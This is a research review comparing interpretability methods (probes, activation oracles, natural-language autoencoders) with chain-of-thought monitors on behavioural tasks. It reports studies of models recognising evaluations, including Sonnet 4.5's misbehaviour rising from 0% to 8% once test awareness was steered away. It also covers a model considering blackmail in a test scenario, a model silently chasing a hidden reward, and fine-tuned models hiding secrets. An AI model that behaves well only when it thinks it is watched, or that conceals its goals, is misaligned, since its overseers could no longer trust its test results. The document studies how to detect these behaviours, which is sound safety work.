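The score is the true positive rate (TPR), the fraction of "yes" cases that a method gets right, multiplied by the true negative rate (TNR), the fraction of "no" cases it gets right. A method that always answers "yes" has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, so it scores 0. A method that guesses "yes" at random with probability p has an expected score of p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. A score below 0.25 can therefore come from a strong bias towards one answer, even if the method's answers contain some useful information.

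GPT-5.2 had this bias. With a few examples, the yes-or-no monitor answered "yes" every time and so scored 0. Without examples, it answered "yes" 97% of the time, which means about two "no" answers in 58 cases. Even if both were correct, its score would be only 1 × 2/29 ≈ 0.07. The researchers tried several prompts but could not remove the bias. The monitors that gave scores from 0 to 100 ranked the cases a little better, but their AUC of 0.60 to 0.62 was not far above chance.

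All three probes had an AUC above 0.90 in the out-of-distribution test. This test used the same 58 maths cases as the in-distribution one, but the researchers trained the methods on other subjects, such as ethical dilemmas, chemistry and reading comprehension. TF-IDF also beat every monitor by a wide margin. Like the SAE probe, it did better when trained on the other subjects than on maths, probably because the non-maths data was more varied.

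With only 58 cases, the scores are imprecise. A method that got 80% of each group right would score 0.64, with a margin of error of about 0.16. This is precise enough to distinguish the probes from monitors that almost always answer "yes", but not to rank the probes against each other.

### Results on the other tasks

No method was best on every task. In the hint task, the user says that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. In the first version, the professor could be wrong, and monitors reached an AUC above 0.96 because they could often succeed just by checking whether the model's answer was correct. After the researchers made the hint always point to the right answer, monitors scored 0.77 on g-mean² for data like the training data, ahead of TF-IDF at 0.65 and the attention probe at 0.60. On out-of-distribution questions about everyday physical tasks, such as removing marker pen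 from furniture, the attention probe scored 0.67, while the monitor without examples fell to 0.46 and TF-IDF to 0.40. These out-of-distribution results cover 1,196 replies but only 20 questions, so the attention probe's lead could depend on a few unusual questions.

For sycophancy, the linear probe scored 0.81 on moral anecdotes and the best monitor scored 0.83. When the researchers switched to judgements about sarcasm, probes and monitors fell to about chance, and TF-IDF's score dropped the least. AUC fell less, which suggests that the methods could still partly rank the replies but that the cut-offs chosen on the anecdotes did not suit the sarcasm data.

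Repeated runs can't always show whether a particular reply was sycophantic. Suppose a model takes a certain view in 10% of replies to a neutral question and in 50% after the user expresses that view. About a fifth of the agreeing replies would have agreed anyway, but nobody can tell which ones. Ivanova and colleagues adjust the true positive rate to allow for this.

On self-deletion, the linear and SAE probes had the highest g-mean² scores. Their AUC was similar to that of the monitors that gave scores, so their lead came mainly from better cut-offs. Monitors did well at recognising unusually long or short reasoning, and only the attention probe matched the best of them. GPT-5.2 is a language model too, so it may be able to estimate how much reasoning a problem usually needs.

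Most methods were close to chance at recognising unusual answers. TF-IDF kept 98% of its score on new data, but the score was already low, and went from 0.246 to 0.241. On the follow-up question about confidence, no method scored above 0.48 even on familiar data. This question is hard partly because Qwen has no access to its earlier reasoning when it rates its confidence, so a method has to predict the reply that the reasoning led to, and then how that reply affected the rating.

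For answer entropy, the researchers interrupt Qwen after a sentence, add the words "So, the answer is:", and read the probability of each option. They then calculate:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The entropy H is zero when Qwen is certain and ln 4 ≈ 1.39 when four options are equally likely. On familiar data, the attention probe explained 42% of the variance in H. Across four new datasets, every method's median result was worse than always guessing the average. Average H ranged from 0.03 to 0.45 across these datasets, so the methods may have detected real differences in certainty but predicted them on the wrong scale.

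The compression task needed a separate set of methods, and none did very well. When only one sentence was removed, the choice of sentence sometimes affected the model's output about as much as removing almost all of the early reasoning.

### Did access to activations help?

On average across the seven main tasks, the three probes and TF-IDF all beat every monitor in the OOD tests. But TF-IDF uses only the text, so access to the model's internals can't explain its success. The probes and TF-IDF also learned from thousands of labelled examples on some tasks (46,160 for reasoning termination), while the monitors had a handful or none. Comparing the probes with TF-IDF gives better evidence of whether internals help, and the results are mixed. The attention probe did much better on the professor's hint, but TF-IDF held up better on sycophancy. A language model trained on the same labelled texts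 would be a stronger baseline than TF-IDF's word counts.

The choice of tasks also put the monitors at a disadvantage. Ivanova and colleagues looked for tasks on which GPT-5.2 does poorly, and they acknowledge that most of their tasks are unlike realistic deployment because monitors already do well on realistic ones. The average gap is therefore weak evidence of how probes and monitors would compare on an ordinary safety problem.

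Better prompts might have helped GPT-5.2, and two later papers provide relevant evidence. *When "Just Read the Chain of Thought" Fails*, an ICLR workshop paper on five of the tasks, also finds that methods trained for a task can do well while standard monitors generalise poorly. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, an ICML workshop paper on all nine tasks, adds monitors with optimised prompts, human reviewers, and an agent with interpretability tools. The optimised monitors and the human reviewers often did no better than chance, so bad prompts are less likely to explain the original result. Monitors, trained classifiers and the agent each did best on different tasks. A combination of all the methods, chosen on familiar data and scored on new data, beat the human reviewers on six of seven tasks.

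### Changing what the model should believe

Some facts about a model may never show up in its behaviour, however often researchers run it. One example is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 decided not to blackmail the engineer and did not mention suspecting a test in its reasoning. However, the NLA's description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

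Nobody can directly check whether Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made changes that should raise or lower that belief and checked whether the NLA's descriptions changed accordingly. For each transcript, they ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from the model's responses, and another language model checked the descriptions for signs of evaluation awareness. A description that merely mentioned an exam-like format did not count. The researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automated grader on 97% of them.

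A single positive description was enough to flag the whole transcript, which makes the measure sensitive but also lets small errors add up. If the NLA or the grader produced a false alarm on one token in a thousand, and the errors were independent, the measure would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰).

The researchers first compared tests with real use. They flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for coding, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. This is reasonable evidence that the NLA detects something the model does not say. But tests also differ from real use in subject and style, and an NLA could respond to those differences rather than to a belief that the model is being tested.

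Rewriting the tests to be more realistic partly addresses this problem. For example, the researchers turned a formal chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted help identifying it. The rate of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same on all 11 rewritten evaluations, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise. The rewrites kept the task the same, so a difference in subject can't explain the fall. However, an NLA that detected only test-like wording would give the same result, because the rewrites also changed the wording.

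The researchers also steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness. They found the direction by comparing activations from a prompt that said the model was being tested with those from a matched control prompt. On all six evaluations, steering towards awareness raised the rate of flagged transcripts and steering away lowered it, even on tests where the model never wrote about being evaluated. However, steering changes the same activations that the NLA reads, so the NLA may have described the added direction. This check therefore shows that the NLA can detect such a change, but is weaker evidence that it detects the model's own beliefs.

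The blackmail test offered a more direct check, because the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. The NLA measure flagged fewer transcripts than a plain reading of the text did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute this mainly to sampling, since 50 tokens from a response of several thousand could easily miss the relevant sentence. But sampling can't explain why they also found no sign of awareness in descriptions of tokens right next to the model's own statement.

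They conclude only that the measure moves in the same direction as the model's belief, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks there is a 20% chance of being in a test. They acknowledge that linear probes might also work, as might asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. They prefer the NLA to a follow-up question because a model could work out the answer only when asked, or could lie. They did not compare the two, so it is still unclear how much the NLA adds to a follow-up question, which takes far fewer resources.

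### Finding the cause in the training data

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to a prompt written entirely in English. In one transcript, the prompt mentioned vodka and the model answered in Russian. The word "vodka" does not seem to have caused the switch, because the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

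Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then examined five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. In every one, the NLA's descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model used it, and hardly mentioned other foreign languages. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. The researchers therefore suspected that the training data included foreign prompts that had been translated into English while their replies were left in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for faint signs of a user's "real" language. The researchers later found data that matched this description.

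This is stronger evidence for a method than a plausible explanation alone, because the NLA led to a prediction about something outside the model that could easily have been wrong. It doesn't prove that the faulty data caused the behaviour. Testing that directly would require retraining the model without the data to see whether the switches stopped, which is very expensive for a model of this size. It is also unclear whether the researchers needed the NLA. Someone who had seen a model answer English prompts in Russian might well have searched the training data for English prompts with Russian replies.

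NLAs had a smaller role in another case, in which Opus 4.6 repeatedly worked out the correct answer to a maths problem, 24, but kept writing 48. The researchers already suspected that the model had memorised problems with wrong answers, and they used the NLA to investigate.

Other cases can't be checked against training data. In one, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a calculation tool rigged to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that instead of the tool. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how SAE features contribute to an output. The graph also showed the earlier answer influencing the output more than the tool's result did. Agreement between two interpretability methods supports the explanation, but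 less strongly than finding the faulty training data would, because both methods could be wrong.

An independent check matters because NLAs often invent details. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared NLA descriptions of ordinary text with the original, broad themes were correct more often than specific claims. A description of a passage on Korean history might get the subject right but name a source that the passage never mentions. Claims that recurred across nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore treat NLA descriptions as hypotheses to test by other means. Their accuracy figures cover only claims about the input text, and claims about the model's thinking could be more or less reliable.

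### Changing the model's activations

Researchers can also test a claim about a model's internals by changing the activations to match a different claim and checking whether the behaviour changes as expected. When Opus 4.6 writes a couplet that should end in "rabbit", the NLA's descriptions mention that word before the model begins the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description to mention a mouse instead, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. The new line ended in "mouse" or a rhyme for it about half the time. But the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the steering might have made that word more likely without changing any plan.

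A test with numbers avoids this problem. The researchers asked for a random odd number but included a formula in the model's instructions that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the NLA's description so that even numbers earned a penalty, and steered the model with the difference. Every reply was still a number, and the model gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random direction, which makes it unlikely that general disruption caused the change. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

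The best-known case involves Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Google DeepMind, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action in them. When a team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the measured rate rose to about 8%.

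Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, a news article, adds that features for "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger over training. Steering against such features made the model mention being tested much less often and, in some cases, behave worse. According to Hua, in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the team's sources for steering directions included SAE features and pairs of contrasting prompts, which stated that a scenario was either fictional or real. Google DeepMind reports that the best direction came from a single pair of prompts, and that SAEs did not beat it despite years of work on them.

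The rise from 0% to 8% may mean that the model had behaved well only because it recognised the tests, and that steering revealed how it would otherwise act. Alternatively, the direction might contain concepts related to misalignment, so that subtracting it made a well-behaved model behave badly. Google DeepMind doubts that this happened here but considers it important to check. Steering carries this kind of risk in general. In AuditBench, for example, steering models towards honesty made them confess to faults they didn't have.

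Steering with a random direction of the same strength would help rule out general disruption, but not the possibility that the tested direction happens to carry misaligned concepts. A better test would steer two model organisms, one trained to misbehave only when it thinks nobody is testing it and another trained to behave well everywhere. A direction without such concepts should make the first model misbehave and leave the second unchanged. Hua has worked on model organisms that behave differently during evaluations, which could serve as the first model.

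Without such a check, nobody knows whether 8% or 0% is closer to the rate Sonnet 4.5 would show in real use. Google DeepMind also considers today's alignment tests highly contrived, so neither figure is a good estimate of that rate. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the internal representations of the newer Claude Sonnet 5 also appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real use, though this awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

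### What can a single case show?

The language-switching case shows that an NLA can point researchers towards a real fault in training data. The Sonnet 4.5 case shows that steering can change the result of a safety test on a leading model. One sound example is enough to support claims like these, but it doesn't show how often a method works, because researchers tend to publish the cases that worked. If a method had only a 10% chance of producing a correct lead by luck in each investigation, a team that used it in 20 unrelated investigations would still have an 88% chance of at least one success to write about (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88).

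Case studies also rarely include a second team working on the same problem without the method, so they usually can't show how much the method helped. Google DeepMind's team says it chose the Sonnet 4.5 case because it was unusually clear, and that its support for practical tasks comes from many projects and doesn't depend on this one.

The auditing game with the hidden reward-model objective makes NLAs look less effective but is more informative, because the researchers counted the many failures as well as the successes. Teams that audit real models could collect similar figures by recording every investigation that used a method, writing down the method's prediction before looking at the training data, and giving some of the same problems to colleagues without the method.

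## Which tasks suit a panel of behavioural tests?

A single behavioural task can favour a method for reasons unrelated to how well it reads a model, so a fair comparison needs several. If a task is badly built, a method can also score well by guessing, or score poorly because it missed information that was never in the activations. Ivanova and colleagues therefore want every task to be objective, nontrivial, tractable and free of confounders.

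### Four requirements for a task

A task is objective if someone else could produce the labels again and get nearly the same ones. Predicting whether Qwen will soon stop reasoning meets this standard because each label in the test set comes from 50 runs. Predicting whether a model will pick a random number of 50 or below does not meet it if each label comes from a single run. If the model picks a low number 60% of the time, labels from two separate runs would agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and a method that identified the model's preference perfectly would still be marked wrong in 40% of cases.

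A task is nontrivial if existing general methods, such as a language model that reads the chain of thought, don't already solve it on new kinds of data. The reasoning termination task qualifies, since GPT-5.2 did worse than random guessing on the out-of-distribution test. Detecting false claims that a model presents as fact probably doesn't qualify. Karvonen and colleagues found in an informal experiment that an activation oracle could spot such claims from a single activation, but simple prompting also worked well. Ivanova and colleagues worry less about tasks that a specially trained probe can solve, because a general method that did as well would still be an advance.

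A task is tractable if a perfect method could get a perfect score. Probes do well on reasoning termination, which shows that this task has a strong signal. Predicting exactly which random number the model will pick in one run is not tractable, because the final choice depends on a random draw that happens after the model has computed its activations. Many cases are less clear, because repeated failures can't show that a task has no signal. Nearly every method was close to chance at recognising unusual answers, which could mean that the methods are weak or that a single chain of thought contains no sign of how rare its answer is.

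A task is free of confounders if methods can't succeed through a shortcut. When the task is to say whether a chain of thought is unusually long for its puzzle, long examples tend to contain more words, so a method could use word count as a shortcut. Ivanova and colleagues removed this shortcut by pairing long and short examples with similar word counts, which cut the average gap to 2.4%. A task that hides the start of a chain of thought and asks about it would have a confounder. Later activations contain information about the hidden words, so a probe would beat a monitor only because it has access to more of the text.

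A task that fails the nontrivial requirement can still help developers compare versions of the same method. For example, anyone who reads a chain of thought can count how often "strawberry" appears in it, but a good activation oracle should be able to do so from activations alone, so its developers could use this task to compare versions. AObench, a suite of 11 tests introduced in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, includes a task of this kind that measures how often an oracle gets the subject of a problem completely wrong, for instance by talking about hens when the problem concerns ice cubes. An oracle that fails this task is unlikely to be reliable on harder questions, but one that passes may still be no better than reading the text. Evaluators should therefore report these scores separately from those used to compare different methods.

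### Text inversion

Any method that reads activations can benefit from text inversion, but activation oracles are especially likely to, because in about 600,000 of their roughly one million training examples the task is to produce the words before or after a given point in a text.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) showed that a model could do as well on earlier evaluations without access to activations. They tested the method that activation oracles build on, using questions such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. On a Llama model, the method averaged 64%, and so did the same model when given only the original text and the question. On Ministral, the text alone did better, at 68% against 61%.

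They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations and gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary language model. This procedure matched or beat the original method on four of the six kinds of question when both used the same layer. The questions were therefore unsuitable for testing whether a method learns anything beyond the text.

An oracle can also answer from what it learned in training. To test this, Li and colleagues invented people with attributes such as a home country and a favourite food, and trained the target model on their biographies. The oracle's predecessor gave the right country 72% of the time when the attributes matched what people might guess from the names. Its accuracy fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the attributes, and to zero when they used made-up ones. They also reversed the test by training the model that reads activations,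 but not the target, on the made-up facts. The model that reads activations then gave the right favourite food 45% of the time.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, looked for both problems in the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues had released. For one test, they wrote 25 pairs of problems in which one version left out a necessary fact. The complete version of one problem gives a swimming pool's length and width, while the incomplete version gives only its floor area. They chose 54 fragments of Qwen3-32B's reasoning that don't reveal whether the problem is complete, such as "That means we only need to". They gave the oracle the activations at these fragments and asked it whether the model was missing information.

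| Problem | Words at the tested point | Oracle reported missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Qwen's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | Qwen's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete version | 57% |

By copying the fragments, the researchers got identical words with different model states. The oracle still gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases. It never correctly identified the missing fact, and it often indicated a gap when nothing was missing.

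The oracle seems to have responded mainly to the words at the tested point. Text inversion doesn't fully explain this result, because an oracle that had recovered the earlier text from the activations could have learned that the problem was incomplete and changed its answer. The activations at the tested point may also have held no trace of the missing fact, in which case no method could have passed. Training a probe to distinguish the two conditions would help settle this.

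AObench includes a similar test, which takes identical tokens from different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answer changes. An oracle that fails is not using the context, but one that passes may still be using text inversion, because the activations also carry information about the earlier words, which differ between contexts.

### Changing the reason for a mistake

Jakkli and colleagues also asked the oracle why Qwen was about to backtrack, or stop and reconsider its reasoning. They collected 2,300 cases in which the preceding text did not make the reason obvious. About 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific. After they removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, about 5% remained.

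The oracle did better than two text-only baselines. A language model given only the words at the tested point answered none of 181 cases correctly, and it answered 51 correctly when it was also given the user's prompt. But an activation can contain information about everything the model being studied has read so far, so a baseline given only a few words makes the oracle look better than it is. A fair baseline would receive all of that text.

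In a further test, the researchers edited an earlier part of the reasoning so that Qwen would backtrack for a different reason, but kept the words at the tested point the same. In one example, Qwen originally checks that 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and in the edited version it checks only the last digit. The oracle described the use of algebraic identities for the original and uncertainty about the digits beyond the last for the edited version.

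The oracle updated its answer correctly in 8 of 15 edited cases. Of the other seven answers, five did not change and two changed to a wrong reason. The eight successes are ambiguous, because the edits had put the right answer in the text just before the tested point, and each time the oracle repeated a keyword from that text. A better test would change something much earlier and leave the nearby text alone. This is hard to do, since many of the edits made Qwen stop backtracking or backtrack for an unrelated reason.

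### Controls for text inversion

Running the oracle without activations is an easy way to check whether its answers depend on them. Jakkli and colleagues did this while studying Chinese models that conceal politically sensitive facts, and the oracle's answers were as good or better without activations. The oracle was a fine-tuned version of Qwen, so the facts were already in its weights.

Li and colleagues suggest testing for knowledge that the target has and the oracle lacks, such as knowledge the target gained from fine-tuning or more recent training data. Another option is to choose questions that the two models answer differently when they read the same text. If the oracle switches to the target's answer after receiving the target's activations, those activations probably supplied the information.

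A more demanding control is a model trained on the same questions as the oracle, but given the full preceding text instead of activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes an experiment with this control from early in the project. The two models performed similarly, but the researchers were not confident enough in the experiment to treat it as strong evidence. If the result held up across tasks, oracles would add little to monitoring a model by reading its text. They could still show whether a particular activation contains a piece of information, which reading the text can't do.

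### Accuracy, AUC and context

A method can also fail a task because of how researchers score its output. Bauer and colleagues argue that this explains much of the poor performance that Jakkli and colleagues reported. Oracles built from Qwen often answer "no" to every yes-or-no question. On one sycophancy task, the original oracle had an accuracy of only 0.50, but its AUC, calculated from how strongly it favoured "yes" over "no", was 0.83.

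A made-up example shows how accuracy and AUC can differ. Suppose an oracle assigns "yes" probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.15 to three sycophantic replies, and 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 to three frank ones. Every probability is below 0.5, so the oracle answers "no" each time and its accuracy is 0.50. But the sycophantic reply has the higher probability in eight of the nine pairs of one sycophantic and one frank reply, so the AUC is 0.89. Lowering the cut-off to 0.25 would classify five of the six replies correctly.

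AUC is therefore the better measure of how much information a method has extracted. It doesn't show whether the method would be usable on a single new reply, because that requires a cut-off, and a cut-off chosen on one kind of data may not suit another. A panel can report both AUC and accuracy at a cut-off fixed before the final test.

The reply answers only part of the criticism, because Jakkli and colleagues also reported an AUC of 0.60 on a different sycophancy test, and a bias towards "no" can't explain a low AUC. A probe on the same activations scored 0.77, but that is probably too high because they evaluated it on its training data. Their dataset had only ten prompts with a user's opinion and ten without. If the AUC of 0.60 comes from one reply per prompt, its margin of error is about 0.25 either way, and the two teams' results are statistically compatible.

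A high AUC also doesn't show what the oracle detected. In Ivanova and colleagues' sycophancy task, a baseline that used only the model's uncertainty scored 0.83 too. AObench's sycophancy test draws on the same collection of moral anecdotes, so an oracle could do well there by detecting uncertainty.

An arithmetic test raises a similar question about bias. Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle which number Qwen was about to output, and it repeatedly answered "10" or "12", including when the right answer was −8369. They acknowledge that the right number might have ranked high among the oracle's possible answers. The longest problems may also have been impossible for the oracle, because Qwen had to answer without writing out any steps and may not have computed the result. That doesn't explain why the oracle also failed on 1 + 1.

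Bauer and colleagues also argue that some tests give the oracle too few activations. They asked the oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack and graded the answers out of five. The original oracle averaged 1.26 with the final token's activation and 2.10 with activations from the last 50 tokens. It matched the baseline, Qwen3-8B reading the full text, when given activations from about 20 tokens, and beat it when given 50. A score of 2.10 is still low, and a stronger language model might have been harder to beat.

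More context doesn't always help. Karvonen and colleagues got better results from a single token when the oracle had to find a secret word. A lack of context doesn't explain the AUC of 0.60 on sycophancy either, because the oracle had activations from the model's whole reply. Since the best amount of context depends on the task, researchers should choose it on separate validation data for every method they compare.

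Open-ended answers need different scoring because they can be too vague to be wrong. Jakkli and colleagues classified 49.4% of 77 oracle responses as vague or generic, such as a statement that the model was uncertain about its calculations. When given four possible reasons for backtracking, the oracle chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw the same tokens. With only 15 questions, that is a difference of about three correct answers. Multiple-choice questions are easier to grade, but they supply the right answer, which an auditor of a real model would have to think of.

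### Published analyses as an answer key

Researchers could use published human analyses as the right answers instead of planting behaviours or running a model many times. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, using an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. The agent ran experiments on the components of six circuits that human researchers had already analysed, then described what each component did. GPT-5 matched these descriptions to the published ones. The agent appeared competitive with the human experts, but Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to distrust the comparison.

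Some of the published answers were doubtful. One paper had described a component of a small model as a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends mainly to the token just before the current one. When Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent could therefore lose marks for correctly rejecting the published label.

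Claude had also memorised at least one analysis of a circuit, the one that completes sentences like the earlier example about Mary and John. When asked directly, it could list the circuit's components and their roles without running an experiment. GPT-5, the judge, showed signs of remembering the same circuit. Claude's memorisation would have been easy to miss, because Claude did not mention that it recognised the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms and still made mistakes. For another circuit, Claude could guess an algorithm close to the published one without any apparent memory of the paper.

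To check how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Its accuracy fell sharply once the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so it was not relying on memory alone. Below that level, accuracy barely changed, perhaps because the agent remembered the answer or could still detect the pattern.

Comparing only the final answers also hides how the agent reached them. A simpler system that received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments of its own scored about as well as the agent. Haklay and colleagues see this as a flaw in the evaluation, because the agent had tested whether its ideas held on new prompts. The result could also mean that the extra experiments did not improve the agent's conclusions.

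They propose a check that needs no human answers. If two components do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. The size of the change measures how different the components are, and a grouping scores well if the components in each group are more similar to each other than to the rest. On a scale from −1 to 1, the human groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21 and random ones between −0.28 and −0.18. The check therefore detects some real structure, but it tests only the grouping. An agent could group the components correctly and describe their function wrongly without lowering its score.

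Published analyses are still useful for finding surprising disagreements to investigate. A fact about the model's behaviour is a better answer key for scoring, because anyone who doubts it can check it by running the model again.

### The four tasks in the activation oracle paper

Karvonen and colleagues compared activation oracles with other methods on four tasks. All four require a method to discover something that researchers had planted in a model through fine-tuning:

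- **Taboo:** find the secret word that a model hints at but never says. There are 20 models, each with its own word.
- **User gender:** find out which gender a model assumes its user to be. The model has learned to deny that it knows.
- **Secret side constraint:** find a hidden instruction that the model follows without mentioning it. The instruction appears in the prompt in base64, a standard way of encoding text.
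- **Emergent misalignment:** work out what kind of harmful advice a model learned to give, from the difference between its activations before and after fine-tuning.

The oracles matched or beat every competing method, including black-box ones, on three of the four tasks. On Taboo, they found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best other white-box method. The gap was smaller on the secret side constraint, at 59% against 52%, and a black-box method beat both by having the model continue a user's message from an opening such as "The secret is".

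The first three tasks are objective, because the researchers know exactly what each model is hiding. Two of them also resist text inversion well, because the secret word and the user's gender never appear in the text that inversion would recover. But someone who recognised the encoding could decode the hidden instruction from the prompt. A text-only baseline with a decoding tool would show how much this matters.

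Emergent misalignment is the weakest task. Another language model grades the answers out of five, and a score of two means the auditor has identified the subject of the harmful advice. Higher scores require noticing that the model is misaligned or that something is wrong with it. But only one of the six models showed misalignment beyond its narrow subject, so higher scores may have been impossible for the other five. The oracle and the best competing white-box method both averaged about two. They may be equally good, or the task may have been unable to distinguish them.

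An extra test in the paper gives better evidence against text inversion. Karvonen and colleagues made their own version of the dataset of invented people and gave the target a prompt containing only a person's name. With the full training data, oracles for open models named the right attribute about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for the same models without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These scores are low, but the oracles were trained on activations from the original models, which did not know the invented facts, so some information must have come from the fine-tuned model's activations.

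The four tasks are too similar to work well as a panel. They all test discovery in models that researchers deliberately fine-tuned, and three come from one earlier study by Cywiński and colleagues (2025). Fine-tuning may leave a simple trace that oracles are good at detecting. Jakkli and colleagues found that an oracle could detect a very weak push towards talking like a pirate before any change was visible in the text. If fine-tuning acts like such a push, success on several of these tasks could have the same cause.

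Karvonen and colleagues tried to weaken this trace by mixing in ordinary conversations, which made up 90% of the fine-tuning data for Taboo and user gender and 50% for emergent misalignment. They acknowledge that their models are still simpler than models produced by realistic training. The oracles also started with a copy of each model from before the fine-tuning, which an auditor may not have if the behaviour emerged earlier in training.

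### Putting a panel together

A better panel would combine tasks with different weaknesses. Existing work already supplies most of the parts:

| Task | What it tests | Origin of the behaviour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a hidden behaviour, as in AuditBench | Discovery | Planted | Fine-tuning may leave an unusually clear trace |
| Trace replies in the wrong language to their cause | Discovery | Natural | Few cases have a known cause |
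| Predict decisions from a hidden rule, as in Pando | Prediction | Planted | The input format suits gradient methods |
| Predict when a model will stop reasoning | Prediction | Natural | A trained text classifier also does well |
| Stop a user's opinion from changing the verdict | Intervention | Natural | Damage to the model can look like success |

When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, they know what a method should find in a discovery task. Tests on natural behaviours show whether the method also works on models that nobody altered for the test. A panel with only prediction tasks would favour probes, which need labelled examples of a behaviour and so can't discover an unknown one.

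For the intervention task, researchers could apply Ivanova and colleagues' measure of sycophancy to the changed model. They would also have to check that the model's neutral verdicts stayed the same, since a model that answered at random would also be unaffected by the user.

A panel is less likely to mislead when its tasks have different weaknesses. Suppose each task has a 20% chance of favouring a useless method through a shortcut. The chance that three tasks all favour the method is 20% if they share the same shortcut, but only 0.8% (0.2³) if their shortcuts are independent.

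Each task should cover several models, because results can differ greatly between them, as the oracles' scores of 14% and 35% on invented people show. Each task also needs about 350 independent items per method to give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 60% and 70%. They may need fewer if both methods are tested on the same items. Most of the tests in this section used far fewer items.

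An out-of-distribution test can change the test items or the training data. With new test items, a lower score may mean only that the new items are harder. Ivanova and colleagues ruled out that explanation for reasoning termination and self-deletion by keeping the test items fixed. Both kinds of test are useful, since people will also apply a method to new kinds of cases in practice.

Some test items should stay hidden from the people who develop the methods. This matters even more when the method or the judge is a language model, because its training data may describe a public task. Hiding items is easiest for objective tasks, since the organisers can apply the same labelling procedure to new prompts or a newly released model. Taboo would need new models trained on new words, and a discovery task needs a new behaviour once its answer is public.

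## Do gains on probing measures carry over to behavioural tasks?

Probing scores are much easier to compute than the success rate of an audit, so researchers would like to use them to decide which methods to develop. This works only if methods with better probing scores also tend to do better on behavioural tasks. The tool-to-agent gap in AuditBench is a reason to doubt that they do, because even quick tests modelled on an audit did not reliably predict which tools would help in one.

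### How to measure transfer

Researchers can rank the same methods on a probing measure and on a behavioural task, then calculate Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. The result means little if they compare only a few methods. With six methods, the correlation must be at least 0.886, positive or negative, to pass the usual 5% test. If the two measures were unrelated, all 720 possible orders would be equally likely, and 24 of them (3.3%) would give a correlation that strong. The next possible value, 0.829, fails the test because chance would produce a correlation at least that strong 5.8% of the time.

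With six methods, then, the correlation can be significant only if the two rankings differ by no more than two swaps between neighbours. With four methods, even identical rankings would not be significant. A weak correlation across so few methods is also uninformative, because researchers would need about 30 methods to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5.

Noise in the scores also makes transfer look weaker than it is, an effect called attenuation. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between methods. If the noise in one measure is unrelated to the noise in the other, then approximately:

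observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

If a probing measure with a reliability of 0.6 and a behavioural task with a reliability of 0.5 have a true correlation of 0.8, researchers would observe a correlation of about 0.8 × √(0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 0.44. Reliability can be much lower when the methods are similar. In Chanin's comparison of four Matryoshka versions, only 5% of the variance in k-sparse probing scores at k = 1 came from the design. Even if that score and a behavioural task with a reliability of 0.5 would rank the designs identically without noise, the observed correlation would be only about 0.16.

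A weak correlation between probing scores and behavioural scores can mean that the two tests measure different qualities or that at least one of them is noisy. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by training each method several times and repeating both tests to estimate how reliable each one is. Errors that affect both tests can make transfer look stronger than it is. For example, if the same language model grades both, its mistakes may raise or lower both scores together.

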